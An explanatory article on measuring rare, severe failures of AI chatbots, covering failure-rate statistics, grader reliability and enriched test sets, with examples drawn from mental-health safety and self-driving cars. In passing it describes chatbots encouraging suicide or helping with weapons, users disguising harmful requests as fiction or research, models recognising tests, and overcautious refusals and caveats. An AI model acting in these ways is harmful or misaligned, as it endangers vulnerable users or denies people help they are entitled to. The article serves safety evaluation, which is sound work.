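# Testing AI Systems for Rare, Catastrophic Failures in Ordinary Use

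## Why ordinary tests miss rare failures

Developers mostly test AI systems by grading a model's replies to a set of prompts or by reading a sample of real users' conversations with it. Both methods work well for common faults but badly for some of the gravest ones, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user or helping someone plan a mass killing. A system can do these things so rarely that a test of ordinary size contains no instance, yet still do them every day with some of its users. Here, a failure means a response by the AI system that could cause or worsen severe harm. Drug safety and medical screening have long faced the same difficulty with rare events, and much of the mathematics comes from those fields.

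OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users give explicit signs that they may be planning or intending to kill themselves, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

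Even these small shares amount to many people. OpenAI (2025) reported that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week that October. Of 800 million people, 0.07% is 560,000 and 0.15% is 1.2 million. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* later reported more than 1 billion weekly users. If the shares stayed the same, the weekly counts would rise to 700,000 and 1.5 million.

The estimates are easy to misread. Each user counts only once a week, however many messages they send, so the share of users is higher than the share of messages. The two suicide figures use different definitions, and only the one for messages includes implicit signs. Some people appear in more than one category, so adding the categories double-counts them. OpenAI warns that the numbers may change materially as its methods and users change. More important for testing, the figures describe what users bring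 to the chatbot and don't measure how often ChatGPT responded badly.

### Two factors behind every failure rate

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 is risky, meaning that a bad response could cause severe harm. If the model fails in 1% of those 1,000 risky conversations, it fails 10 times a day, or about 3,650 times a year. The failure rate across all conversations is one in a million.

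The calculation is an instance of a general identity:

overall failure rate = prevalence of risky conversations × conditional failure rate

Prevalence is the share of all conversations (or messages, or users) that have a given property, here being risky. The conditional failure rate is the share of risky conversations in which the model fails, and the overall failure rate is the share of all conversations in which it fails. In the example, the overall failure rate is 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

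The identity follows from the law of total probability, which splits the overall rate into failures in risky conversations and failures in all the others. The second part is zero by definition, because a conversation in which no response could cause severe harm cannot contain a failure. In practice it may not be zero, because the person or program that decides which conversations are risky will overlook a few. If the model fails in only one in ten million of the conversations set aside as harmless, that adds another failure a day, and a test restricted to conversations labeled risky would miss it.

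Prevalence and the conditional failure rate need different evidence. Prevalence depends on who uses the product and what is going on in their lives. It changes when the product reaches new groups of users, and perhaps with the season or the news. Testers can measure it only from real traffic, not from prompts they write. The conditional failure rate depends mostly on the model, and testers can measure it before release if their test conversations resemble the risky ones that occur in real use.

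That condition is hard to meet. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports self-harm failure rates for four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The models gave unsafe replies 1.3% to 7.2% of the time on "challenging prompts", which come from real use and had made earlier models misbehave. In production, automated graders found such replies hundreds of times less often, in 3.7 to 5.6 of every 100,000 assistant turns.

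A model's failure rate on test prompts is informative about hard cases, but it is not the model's failure rate across risky conversations in real use. Dividing the production rate by the test rate therefore does not give the prevalence of risky conversations. The result is about 0.08% for GPT-5.1 and about 0.28% for GPT-5.4, and users' distress probably did not almost quadruple between two releases a few months apart. More likely, the prompts overrepresent whatever made the older models fail, so a newer model can improve on them faster than it improves in general. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own tests on difficult mental health conversations, whose error rates do not represent average production traffic.

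Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a thousand safe replies and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, always using the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random replies per request, 74% got at least one harmful answer. Given enough conversations, a tester can get a fair estimate of the average failure rate from one random reply per conversation, but not from replies that always use the most likely next word.

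The two factors also pose separate detection problems, which people often confuse. Detecting a person in danger mainly requires looking at what the user writes, while detecting a bad response requires judging the model's reply in context. A plain answer about the lethal dose of a medicine may be fine for a nursing student but a failure for someone who has just described a plan to die. In the example, a perfect detector of people in danger would flag 1,000 conversations a day, including 990 in which the model responded acceptably. Those flags may be valuable for getting help to people, but they would overstate the number of model failures by a factor of 100.

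### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a tester draws n conversations at random from all traffic and grades every one correctly. If the true overall failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the probability of finding no failures is (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million and n at 100,000, this probability is 0.905. So about nine times in ten, a uniform sample of 100,000 conversations contains no failures, even if the assistant handles ten million conversations a day and fails in about ten of them.

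The same expression tells the tester what a clean sample does rule out. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers know this as the rule of three. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of an inhaled painkiller, the investigators planned for 1,250 patients and calculated beforehand that if none had a liver problem, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. The 3 applies to 95% confidence and becomes 4.6 at 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for any confidence level.

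Here is the rule applied to the example, in which the true rate is one failure per million conversations and ten failures a day.

| Conversations sampled | Chance of finding no failure | 95% upper bound if none appears | Failures a day at that bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 99% | 300 per million | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 30 per million | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 3 per million | 30 |
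| 3,000,000 | 5% | 1 per million | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.3 per million | 3 |

A clean sample of 10,000 is almost useless here because the bound still allows 3,000 failures a day, three times the number of risky conversations. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes 3 million clean conversations. The model in the example only just meets that standard and would rarely pass the test, since it would fail three times on average in that many conversations. A model would need a true failure rate of about one in 28 million to have a 90% chance of passing.

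Ordinary evaluations are nowhere near this size. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations that cover thousands of examples with a deployed model that may process billions of queries a day. Angell and colleagues make the point with smaller numbers: at a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query, a model produces one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.)

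Even very large tests cannot measure failure rates this low. OpenAI's deployment simulation method replays the openings of real conversations through an unreleased model and grades its next response. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method is limited to behaviors that occur in at least 1 in 200,000 messages. The failure in the example is at least five times rarer.

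The rule of three is also the most favorable case, because it assumes that the tester will notice a failure that occurs only once. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of production traffic for new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed only that their audit would catch any kind that appeared at least 10 times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The smallest rate they could rule out was therefore about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given 1 in 233,000 for the same sample.

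Other conditions are easy to break without noticing. If one person in crisis has six conversations in a night, those conversations are not independent, and a sample of 3 million that includes them provides less information than the formula assumes. The tester also has to fix the sample size in advance and accept the result. In the example, each sample of 3 million has a 5% chance of containing no failures. If a tester finds a failure, discards the sample for a plausible reason and draws another, the chance of getting at least one clean sample in ten tries is 40%.

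Stopping a test when the results look good can do similar damage. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) construct a bound that holds at every step of the test simultaneously, so a developer can check it as often as they like and stop whenever it is low enough. The bound is on the probability that the next output shows a kind of failure that no earlier output has shown, rather than on the overall failure rate. They reason that developers can often fix or plan for the kinds of failure they have already seen, so the danger lies in the kinds they haven't.

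What the tester counts also matters, because a bound on the failure rate per conversation does not carry over to a person who keeps trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyze tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In one of their cases, a dangerous task has four stages, and the tester starts the agent ten times at each stage without a single success. Assuming that the agent finds no stage easier in deployment than in the test, the tester can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the task within 169 attempts if each failure sends it back to the beginning, but only within 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

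For a chatbot in ordinary use, the two-factor identity lets a tester avoid reviewing 3 million conversations. The rule of three applies to risky conversations just as it does to all traffic, so 300 risky conversations without a failure bound the conditional failure rate at 1%. Multiplying that by a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 bounds the overall rate at one in a million, the same as before, with a ten-thousandth as many conversations to review. (A uniform sample would need those same 3 million conversations to contain 300 risky ones.) However, the tester must know the prevalence and have 300 conversations that represent the risky ones in real use. The OpenAI figures on self-harm suggest that the second requirement is harder to meet.

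### Why most alarms are false

Real traffic contains too many conversations for people to check them all for risks or failures. At one minute per conversation, one reviewer would need about 25 working years to get through 3 million. Developers therefore use classifiers to flag suspicious conversations and automated graders to judge the replies, but both make mistakes.

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that such a tool catches. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and doctors call it positive predictive value. A tool can have high sensitivity and a low false positive rate and still have terrible precision, because precision depends on prevalence as well. Bayes' formula gives the relation:

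precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both true and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that are harmless but flagged. When true cases are rare, the second share is much larger than the first.

OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a million people take a test with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, it catches 99 of the 100 who are sick but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Only 99 of the 10,098 people who test positive have the disease, a precision of about 1%.

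Risky conversations in the running example are exactly as rare as this disease. A classifier of the same quality would flag about 101,000 conversations a day to catch 990 of the 1,000 risky ones. Failures are a hundred times rarer still. A tool that looked for failures directly, with the same 99% and 1%, would catch nearly all of the ten each day and bury them under 100,000 false alarms, for a precision of about 0.01%. For half of its alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million. (A developer can trade sensitivity against false alarms by moving the threshold at which the tool raises one.)

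The same arithmetic affects estimates of prevalence. If 0.01% of messages truly show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 will roughly double the raw count. This is why OpenAI cautions that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can significantly change the numbers it reports. OpenAI did not publish a sensitivity or a false positive rate with its October 2025 estimates, so outsiders cannot judge how large the error might be.

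Low sensitivity, by contrast, makes a system look safer than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that medical reviewers who find a trial with no reported adverse events ask how thorough the detection methods were. The rule of three can account for missed failures. If the true failure rate is p and a grader catches only half of all failures, the rate of detected failures is p/2. After n conversations with no detected failures, the upper bound on p is therefore 6/n instead of 3/n. Bounding the rate at one in a million then takes 6 million conversations without a detected failure.

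The main approaches to rare failures serve different purposes. Developers can estimate the conditional failure rate before release with an enriched test set, in which risky conversations are deliberately far more common than in real use. For a system that people already use, developers can estimate the overall failure rate by sampling suspicious conversations more often than others and then weighting the results to represent all traffic. A monitor, an automated system that scores live conversations and raises alarms, is meant to find individual failures while someone can still act on them. It can do this well without producing a trustworthy failure rate.

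## Defining the failure and the rate that would be acceptable

All of these approaches require testers to decide which responses count as failures and how many failures would be too many. They should write down both decisions before they collect any data. If a sample contains ten failures and a tester later reclassifies five borderline ones as acceptable, the measured failure rate halves.

### What counts as a failure

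Two people will not apply a phrase like "could cause or worsen severe harm" in the same way, so graders need more concrete criteria. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and the desired and undesired replies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) studied the scoring rules of VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Graders judge, among other things, whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them directly and guides the user to human help. They rate the chatbot on each point, using ratings such as "Best Practice" or "High Potential for Harm", and one serious fault is enough for the worst rating.

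Whether omissions count as failures can affect the failure rate more than any other part of the definition. When GPT-4o graded 90 simulated conversations by the VERA-MH rules, it gave the worst rating to 45 because the chatbot never established whether the user was suicidal or in danger, and to only 2 because the chatbot shared information about suicide methods. The failure rate is therefore about 2% if only sharing such information counts, and at least 50% if omissions count too. Clinicians have good reason to care about omissions. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), therapists and AI safety researchers compared replies with clinical guidelines and noted that a chatbot that ignores a risk factor the user has mentioned may come across as dismissive. But a combined rate would mostly measure omissions, so it is better to record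 omissions and harmful content separately.

Crash statistics for self-driving cars have a similar problem. Until 2025, US rules required companies to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) estimated that a human driver would probably have reported only 22% of 736 such crashes to the police. Counting only those, it found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

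Experts disagree even with written guides. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses for OpenAI, and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. That level of agreement may be tolerable when many responses are bad, but it makes a rate near zero impossible to measure. If two clinicians disagree about 26% of responses, one of them called each of those responses a failure, so on average each clinician called at least 13% of all responses failures. In the running example, the true failure rate for risky conversations is 1%, or 10 of the day's 1,000. Clinicians who disagreed that often would each report at least 130 failures on average.

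OpenAI's clinicians were judging serious mental health situations, and would presumably agree more often about easier ones. But even if they disagreed about only 1% of risky conversations, there would be as many disagreements as failures.

High agreement can also be misleading. Two graders who each pick 1% of conversations at random and call them failures will agree 98% of the time, because neither will have picked most of the conversations. Researchers therefore use measures that correct for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues reached 0.77. Even so, the three who rated each conversation all agreed on only 75% of ratings, and the most common disagreement was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

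Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, got a much worse result. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on five-point scales after a 90-minute training session, and their overall alpha was 0.15. They disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about most other topics. Interviews showed that they judged the replies by different standards. One psychiatrist passed most replies that avoided direct harm, while another thought a safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. A third gave 92% of replies the same low mark for boundaries, mainly because the replies did not remind the user that an AI had written them.

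Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are different clinical philosophies, and that averaging them produces a standard that no expert holds. That seems right, and no amount of extra grading will show which philosophy is correct. But a developer can choose a standard and turn it into questions that all three psychiatrists would answer alike, such as whether the reply told the user that it came from an AI. The VERA-MH form has 30 specific items, which may be why its clinicians agreed so much better. (They also all worked for the same company and got feedback during the study.)

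Some cases will remain unclear. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for chatbots in the role of counselor, had two experts judge 100 dialogues. It measured each expert's agreement with its automated grader after excluding the nine or ten dialogues on which that expert was neutral. Dropping unclear cases makes agreement look better, and in real traffic the dropped cases can outnumber the failures. A tester can instead report two rates, one that counts unclear cases as failures and one that doesn't. If the acceptable rate lies between them, the definition of failure needs more work before anyone collects more data.

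### Messages, conversations and users

The same behavior gives different failure rates depending on what the tester counts. Suppose the assistant in the running example has 20 million users in a week and 40 million in a year. It gives an average of ten replies per conversation, and three bad replies in each conversation where it fails. Its 70 failed conversations a week involve 50 different users, and its failures over a year involve 2,000.

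| Unit | Units with a failure | All units | Rate per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply, in a week | 210 | 700 million | 0.3 |
| Conversation, in a week | 70 | 70 million | 1 |
| User-week (one user in one week) | 50 | 20 million | 2.5 |
| User, over a year | 2,000 | 40 million | 50 |

The last rate is more than 150 times the first, though the assistant behaves identically in every row. OpenAI's estimates show a smaller version of the same effect, with possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.03% of messages but among 0.15% of weekly users. A rate per reply is convenient for comparing two models on the same prompts, but the public wants to know how many people the product endangers, and a rate per user is closer to that.

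Comparing rates with different units is an easy mistake. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. If an analyst compares a driverless fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with a human rate of crashes, the fleet looks twice as dangerous as it is. Comparing one chatbot's failures per message with another's failures per user could produce a much larger error.

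Grading single messages can also miss a failure. Suppose a user mentions one evening that they have said goodbye to friends, then opens a new conversation the next day with a factual question about a medicine. A grader who sees only the second conversation will probably pass a plain answer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this problem, both across conversations and within long ones. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to make better use of earlier warning signs and gave it "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that it keeps for a limited time.

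In tests meant to resemble high-risk situations, OpenAI found that safe responses to signs of suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. For harm to others, the gains were 16% and 52%. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how many failures remain. But if 50% is a relative gain in the share of safe responses, the earlier version responded safely at most two-thirds of the time in the suicide and self-harm tests within long conversations.

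Graders therefore need the whole conversation and sometimes the user's previous ones. A dangerous reply should count as a failure even if the model had no access to the earlier conversation, because the user is at the same risk either way. The remedy in that case may be to give the model more context rather than to retrain it.

Harm may build up even more slowly. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two reported suicides by people who had used companion chatbots intensively for weeks or months. The reports do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths. But if chatbots can cause harm this gradually, perhaps no single reply would look like a failure, and the right unit for counting failures would be one user over several months.

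### From tolerated events to a target rate

An acceptable rate is easier to discuss as a number of events. Suppose a developer decides that it can tolerate at most seven failures a week. With 70 million conversations a week, the target is

7 / 70,000,000 = 1 in 10 million

The model in the example fails ten times as often as the target of 1 in 10 million conversations allows. Dividing that target by the prevalence of risky conversations, 1 in 10,000, gives a target conditional failure rate of 0.1%, while the model fails in 1% of risky conversations. The target has to become stricter as the product grows, because at twice the traffic, a rate of 1 in 10 million means 14 failures a week instead of 7.

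A plain count treats all failures alike, even though some are far worse than others. The usual remedy is to give each kind of failure a severity weight and add up the expected harm:

expected harm per week = sum over all kinds of (failures per week × severity weight)

Suppose that in 60 of the 70 weekly failures the model doesn't offer a suicidal user any help, and that in the other 10 it encourages suicide. A new version would reduce the failures to help to 30 but increase the cases of encouragement to 12. If a failure to help has a weight of 1, the new version is better when encouragement has a weight of 10, because expected harm falls from 160 to 150, but worse when encouragement has a weight of 20, because expected harm rises from 260 to 270.

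Critics of expected-harm sums object that nobody can measure whether the right weight is 10 or 20. Measuring it would require knowing how often each kind of reply leads to injury or death, and what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. Expert judgment is a poor substitute, because the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed no better than chance when they rated the severity of potential harm. Their ratings of severity and likelihood also had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the psychiatrists barely distinguished the two, and an expected-harm sum requires a separate estimate of each.

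This is a good reason not to use a single total as the pass mark. A developer can still use the total to find the weight at which a decision would change. In the example that weight is 15, so a developer who prefers the new version has to believe that encouraging suicide is less than 15 times as bad as failing to offer help. Few people would accept that, even if they could not name the right weight. Where the answer is less obvious, a developer can set a separate limit for each kind of failure, so that a drop in mild failures can't make up for a rise in grave ones.

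### How much data a comparison needs

Human drivers are the obvious benchmark for self-driving cars, but testing the cars against it before release has proved impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

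That figure assumes the cars never kill anyone. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. If the fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, it would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it. Showing a 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulations and pilot studies.

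Waymo has counted events that are more common than fatal crashes. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, and Waymo reported 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. That is almost the distance in the RAND study's simplest case, but most of the evidence came after the cars had started carrying passengers. In its data up to March 2026, Waymo still did not report fatal crashes separately because it had too few miles for a meaningful comparison. The company also simulated how its system would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Before releasing a new version, Waymo uses a safety case rather than the crash statistics to decide whether it is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument that combines test results with an analysis of the system.

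Results for single cities are weak evidence because the samples are small, even when they contain no crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles, which appears in its data as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so average drivers would also have had none 29% of the time.

The other response to the RAND study is that developers already have some confidence in a car from designing and testing it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list in December 2025, asks how much safe driving adds to that confidence. Safe driving can add something useful, but strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the earlier confidence.

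A chatbot developer can also count milder, more common failures, provided that their rate rises and falls with the rate of grave ones. It may not, because a model can learn to add a hotline number to every reply and still encourage a suicidal user in the sentence before it.

Developers often want to know whether a new model fails less than the old one. Suppose the new model halves the failure rate, and the tester grades equally many conversations from each. If the old model is expected to fail λ times in its sample, the new one is expected to fail λ/2 times. The expected difference is λ/2, and its standard deviation is √(λ + λ/2). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations:

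λ/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5λ), so λ = 4 × 1.5 × 2.8² ≈ 47

The tester therefore needs about 50 expected failures from the worse model. At one failure per million conversations, that requires correctly grading 50 million conversations from each model, or five full days of traffic for each. (The formula uses a normal approximation. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes such formulas as inaccurate for very low crash numbers, but the error is small with 50 and 25 expected failures.) Detecting a 20% reduction takes about 350 expected failures, or 350 million conversations per model. If the tester already knows the old model's rate precisely, about 25 million conversations from the new model are enough to detect a halving.

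Grading only risky conversations makes the task manageable. If a model fails in 1% of them, evaluators need to grade 5,000 for each model to expect 50 failures.

Some failures are too rare to detect reliably even by grading every conversation for a year. Suppose the assistant would give real help with a mass-casualty weapon once in 30 billion conversations, or about once in eight years. A developer who graded a year's conversations without a mistake would have an 89% chance of finding no such failure. By the rule of three, that result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as three failures a year, and any one of them might kill thousands of people.

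The acceptable number of failures like these is zero, and no amount of traffic could confirm that a model meets that standard. The developer therefore has to set a requirement it can test before release, such as that specialists cannot get dangerous help from the model in a fixed number of hours. If all the specialists fail, that is evidence that such help is hard to get, but estimating the number of failures a week would also require knowing how many people will try and how skilled and persistent they are.

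## Building a test set rich in dangerous cases

A random sample of traffic would need about 50 million conversations to contain 5,000 risky ones. Collecting risky conversations on purpose, in an enriched test set, takes far less effort. The meaning of the test set's results depends mostly on how the developer found the cases.

### Where the cases come from

Real user conversations flagged by an automated tool are the most realistic source of test cases. OpenAI builds its "Production Benchmarks" from challenging examples in real traffic, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). People in distress use slang, change the subject and mention the important thing in passing, in ways few test authors would invent. But the set will leave out conversations the tool missed. If the tool searches for words like "suicide", the set will contain few conversations in which users write that everyone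 would be better off without them. User complaints and a random sample of conversations that scored just below the tool's threshold can fill some of the gap.

Using real conversations also raises privacy problems. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, and used de-identified transcripts from users who had opted in. That seems the right approach, although users who opt in may differ from those who don't.

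Experts can write cases that have not yet occurred, or that are too rare to turn up in traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a way to get many conversations from a few experts. An expert specifies a user's persona, goals and tactics, and an older Claude model then plays that user in conversations with the model being tested. One group of tests, on covert influence campaigns, runs 10 conversations for each of 16 scenarios. Unlike a fixed script, the simulated user can react to the replies. But a language model playing a desperate teenager may not write like one, and the model being tested may recognize the conversation as a test.

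Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, are another source of test cases. OpenAI also instructs attacker models to get dangerous help from earlier GPT models. Attacks show what a determined user could obtain, but someone in a crisis is usually not attacking the model, so testers need to score attacks separately.

Developers can make synthetic variants of any of these cases by changing one detail, such as the user's age or the point at which a warning sign appears, and then check whether the reply changes. For every case, they should record the source, date, subtype, language, and any model that had already failed on it. For a variant, they should also record the original case.

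### Duplicates, subtypes and languages

Near-duplicates make a test set look larger than it is. A developer can find most of them in three passes. The first removes conversations that are identical apart from capitals, spacing and punctuation. The second looks for short word sequences that conversations share, which exposes templates and lightly edited copies. The third finds paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. No similarity threshold is right for every set, so someone has to read pairs near the threshold and decide whether they test the same thing. The developer should also compare the test set with the model's training data, because the model may have learned the right reply to a case that appears in both.

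Some near-duplicates are worth keeping. A question about a medicine and the same question after a goodbye message may be almost identical as text, and the difference between them is the whole point of the test. The tester can keep both but must allow for the relation between them in the statistics. If a set of n conversations contains m variants of each original, and the results for variants of the same original have a correlation of ρ, then

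effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 100 originals, ten variants of each and a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same original, a set of 1,000 conversations gives only about as much information as 182 independent ones. If the model fails in 1% of them, the 95% interval for its failure rate is roughly 0.3% to 3.8%, compared with 0.5% to 1.8% for 1,000 independent conversations.

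Asking the same question many times has a similar effect. Stamatis and colleagues asked several models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. On the six most dangerous questions, GPT-5.1 gave a direct answer 13.67% of the time. If the 600 replies were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 17%. But a single question accounted for 81 of the 82 direct answers. The repetitions gave a good measure of the model's behavior on that question, but little information about how many other questions would also get direct answers. With a fixed budget for grading, new conversations are usually more useful than more replies to old ones.

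To cover the different kinds of danger, a developer can draw up a grid of subtypes and languages and set a quota for each cell. Anthropic tests single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, which already makes 112 combinations. An average over them can hide a serious weakness. If a model fails 0.5% of the time in six languages and 4% in the seventh, its average is still only 1%. But developers can rarely run enough conversations to measure every cell well. One failure in 100 conversations gives a 95% interval of 0.03% to 5.4% for the failure rate, so the most serious subtypes need larger quotas.

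Translation is an easy way to fill the grid, but the idioms people use to express despair vary from place to place, so native speakers should write some of the cases or find them in real traffic.

Equal quotas also distort the overall failure rate. Suppose half of a test set consists of explicit statements of suicidal intent, on which the model fails 0.2% of the time, and half consists of indirect hints, on which it fails 1.8% of the time. The average failure rate on the test set is 1%. If hints make up 80% of risky conversations in real use, the true failure rate in those conversations is 1.48%, and the assistant in the running example fails about 15 times a day rather than 10.

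### Harmless look-alikes

The test set needs harmless conversations that resemble risky ones, such as a novelist working out how a character dies, a criminologist asking about past massacres, or a student joking that an exam will be fatal. Without them, a model that responded to every mention of death with a hotline number might do well.

The test by Stamatis and colleagues shows how much difference this makes. It used 30 questions that clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. Ash directly answered none of the high-risk questions, while three versions of GPT-5 directly answered them between 34% and 79% of the time. But Ash also directly answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions, which the GPT models always answered directly.

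Even so, the study's abstract counts direct answers as "enabling or harmful content" and reports average rates of 11.27% for Ash and 54.4% for GPT-5 across all 30 questions. Slightly more than half of GPT-5's direct answers were to the nine questions that clinicians had rated as low or very low risk, where the user usually needs a direct answer. The medium group even includes a user who reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, but a tester with no stake in the result could also make the mistake of combining risky and harmless cases in one score.

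Two scores avoid the problem: a failure rate for the risky conversations and an overreaction rate for the look-alikes. Anthropic pairs its harmful requests with acceptable ones from the same 16 areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the acceptable ones. With the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% and refused 0.34%. The system prompt removed about nine-tenths of the failures but led the model to refuse about one acceptable request in 300, and a tester needs both scores to see that trade-off. The results also show why a tester should run the product as users get it, not just the model alone.

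Overreaction includes lectures and unwanted hotline numbers as well as refusals, and any of these can drive a user away. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to add excessive or judgmental caveats to harmless requests.

OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies ChatGPT wrote with and without notes on earlier warning signs. That is reassuring about everyday chats, but they are a weaker check for overcaution because most of them contain nothing that would provoke it.

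People also disguise harmful requests as fiction or research. A set of prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which Stamatis and colleagues also ran, follows each harmful request with the claim that it is for a presentation. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the request looked like an academic or historical exercise. A good test set therefore includes users who say they are novelists or researchers, some with a harmless purpose and some whose earlier messages reveal a harmful one. Otherwise a model could score well by always complying, or always refusing, when a prompt mentions a novel.

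### What the results can estimate

Suppose the tester runs the model on 1,000 independent risky conversations and correctly identifies 10 failures. The estimated conditional failure rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. If these conversations represent the risky ones in real use, the assistant fails about 10 times a day at the running example's prevalence of 1 in 10,000, with an interval of about 5 to 18. This interval accounts only for sampling error in the 1,000 conversations. If the true prevalence is twice the assumed one, the daily estimate and both ends of its interval double.

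The test set doesn't show how common failures are in ordinary use, because the tester chose the mix of cases. If a system fails on 10 of 1,000 dangerous cases, its failure rate is 1%. Adding 1,000 look-alikes that cause no failures lowers the rate to 0.5%, and adding 9,000 lowers it to 0.1%.

Precision has the same defect. Suppose a developer checks an automated grader on 500 failures and 500 acceptable replies, and it flags 450 of the failures and 50 of the acceptable replies. Its precision is 90%, its sensitivity is 90%, and its false positive rate is 10%. Here is the same grader applied to the running example.

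| Conversations graded | True failures | Failures flagged | Acceptable replies flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test set of 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| A day's 1,000 risky conversations | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| All 10 million conversations in a day | 10 | 9 | 1 million | 0.0009% |

Bayes' formula is easier to use here in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged case is real = (sensitivity / false positive rate) × odds before grading

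On a half-and-half set, the odds that a conversation contains a real failure are 1 to 1 before grading. A precision of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then means the sensitivity is nine times the false positive rate. Among risky conversations, the odds before grading are 1 to 99. Multiplying by nine gives 1 to 11, so one alarm in 12 is a real failure. Readers can use the precision on a half-and-half set to work out the precision at any other prevalence, provided the grader's error rates stay the same.

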